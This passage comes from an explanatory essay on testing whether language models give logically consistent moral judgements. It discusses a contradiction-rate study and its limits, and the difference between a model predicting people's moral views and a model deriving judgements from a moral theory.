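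The researchers translated each answer into statements of formal logic, such as "it is obligatory to tell the truth", with the help of other AI models and human annotators. They then checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the scenario and theory.

The highest figure may overstate the problem. Three answers make only three pairs, so each percentage may rest on a handful of comparisons. For example, seven contradictory pairs out of nine would give 78 per cent. The versions of a question also differed in wording and slightly in the moral tension they described, so a careful person might have good reason to answer two of them differently. The models were also small, and we can infer little about larger ones from the result.

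### What a model's consistency would show

Language models learned from human writing, but their moral judgements may not be good evidence about people's. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish between a model's ability to predict how a population's judgements are distributed and its ability to derive a judgement correctly from the principles of a moral theory. A model can do either without the other. It could predict that 70 per cent of people will choose Patient A without being able to justify the choice, or it could apply utilitarianism perfectly and reach answers that most people disagree with.

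A model that always chooses the younger patient is consistent, but it is wrong about how people judge and may have no valid argument for its choice. If a model contradicts itself, that doesn't show that human values are contradictory. It may have misread a question, or learned one answer from consistent utilitarians and another from their consistent opponents.

A model trained on many people's answers could be more consistent than any of them, because their random errors would cancel out. To learn about a particular person, researchers would have to fit a model to her answers alone and test whether it predicts her judgements of new cases when the order and wording change. If it does, she probably has fairly stable values that the model has captured. If it doesn't, either her values shifted or the model left out something she cares about, and the researchers would have to ask for her reasons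 to find out which.
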